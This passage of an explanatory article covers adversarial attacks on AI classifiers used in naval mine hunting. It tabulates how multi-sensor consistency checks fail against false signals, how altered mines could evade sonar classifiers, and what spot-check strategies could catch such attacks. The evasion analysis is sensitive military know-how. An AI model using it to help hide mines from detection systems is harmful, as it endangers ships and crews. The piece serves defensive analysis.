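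The table gives the mean squared error, which for a false contact is the average of its squared confidence. Lower is better.

| Test | Without the checks | With the checks | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Altered image, AIS and radar | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
| Patch, camera only | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One false signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
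| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

When the attack reached only one sensor, readings from the other two contradicted it and the confidence fell to zero. When it reached two sensors, much of the protection disappeared. Walter and colleagues suggest that the checks work better with more false signals because there is more information to compare. That fits the slight improvement from three signals to five, but not the much larger deterioration from one to three. A likelier explanation is that several false signals can confirm each other by chance.

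Image compression also did better than the checks against the altered images, although its results varied more. Walter and colleagues warn that compression can erase small, distant objects. That would be a serious drawback in sonar images, where a mine may cover only a few pixels.

The independence assumption therefore holds only while the attacker can reach just one sensor. For mines, a further problem is that the attacker wants a real object to disappear, so a rule that lowers confidence in anything only one sensor has seen would help them. Results without an attack hint at this problem. The checks reduced the average error, but the spread of the errors implies that confidence in real vessels fell to 0.23 or lower in at least one scene, and the networks normally report nothing below 0.3.

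A mine hunter would do better to investigate a contact that any one sensor flags than to wait until sensors agree. Suppose an altered mine fools the sonar classifier half the time, while a camera recognises it 90% of the time, independently of the sonar. Requiring both to agree would find 45% of such mines, whereas accepting either would find 95%. Accepting either also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of harmless objects, again independently, accepting either flags 19% of them, compared with 1% when both must agree.

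Independent sensors are also harder to find underwater. A mine doesn't broadcast its position, and a camera has to be close to see it. A multiview sonar captures an object from several angles in one pass, which should help against an alteration that works from only one angle. But every view relies on sound reflected from the same object, and the same classifier may process them all.

### Uncertain contacts and false alarms

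Navies rarely publish how confident they must be before they stop investigating a contact. Operators who are still unsure can look again from another direction, send down a camera or a diver, destroy the object as a precaution, or route ships around it. In the Thales demonstration, a remotely operated vehicle made the closer inspection. In Hormuz, the Joint Maritime Information Center kept some areas marked as dangerous even after the US had declared the lanes clear, so ships could avoid places where doubts remained.

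Each of these takes time. Connell estimates that the systems on the littoral combat ships need four hours of maintenance and about 90 minutes of calibration before a mission can start. In Hormuz, a false alarm could also mean sending divers into the water at night, during a war, to examine a rock. An operator who has handled many false alarms has good reason to raise the threshold, which makes evasion easier.

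Checking uncertain contacts more closely won't stop an attack that makes the classifier confident in a wrong answer. The simulated submarine attack described earlier did this, so sending only doubtful cases to a person would not have caught it. Some inspections should therefore go to a random sample of the contacts that the software has confidently dismissed.

In the invented example, the attack leaves 945 dismissed contacts, of which 45 are mines. Inspecting 47 of them, or about 5%, would give the navy roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one mine. Finding one would be a reason to search again, but it would not prove an attack, since the same spot check would find a mine about 36% of the time without an attack. If the opponent had altered only one mine, the spot check would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

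A navy can also check a lane it has already cleared by comparing a new survey with the old one and investigating any object that has appeared since, however the classifier labels it. This should help against repeated mining like Iran's, although moving sediment and fresh debris would cause false alarms.

### Reports of deceived classifiers

No public report appears to attribute a missed mine, in Hormuz or elsewhere, to deliberate deception of an AI system. No missed mine has been confirmed in Hormuz. Maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes there when the Financial Times published its account in September, and Iran's later claims remain unsubstantiated.

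Iran also had easier options than attacking the classifier. A tanker executive quoted by The Jerusalem Post said that small boats cross the strait every night, so replacing a mine takes little effort. Merely claiming that a tanker has hit a mine can keep other ships away and requires no knowledge of the classifier.

As with network intrusions, the lack of reports is weak evidence that such deception has never happened, because a successful attack may go unnoticed or stay secret. To confirm an attack, investigators would need to recover the mine, find it in the old sonar recordings and check what score the classifier gave it. They would also need to compare that score with the score for an unaltered mine of the same type on a similar seabed, because burial, a poor image or gaps in the training data could each have caused the same miss.
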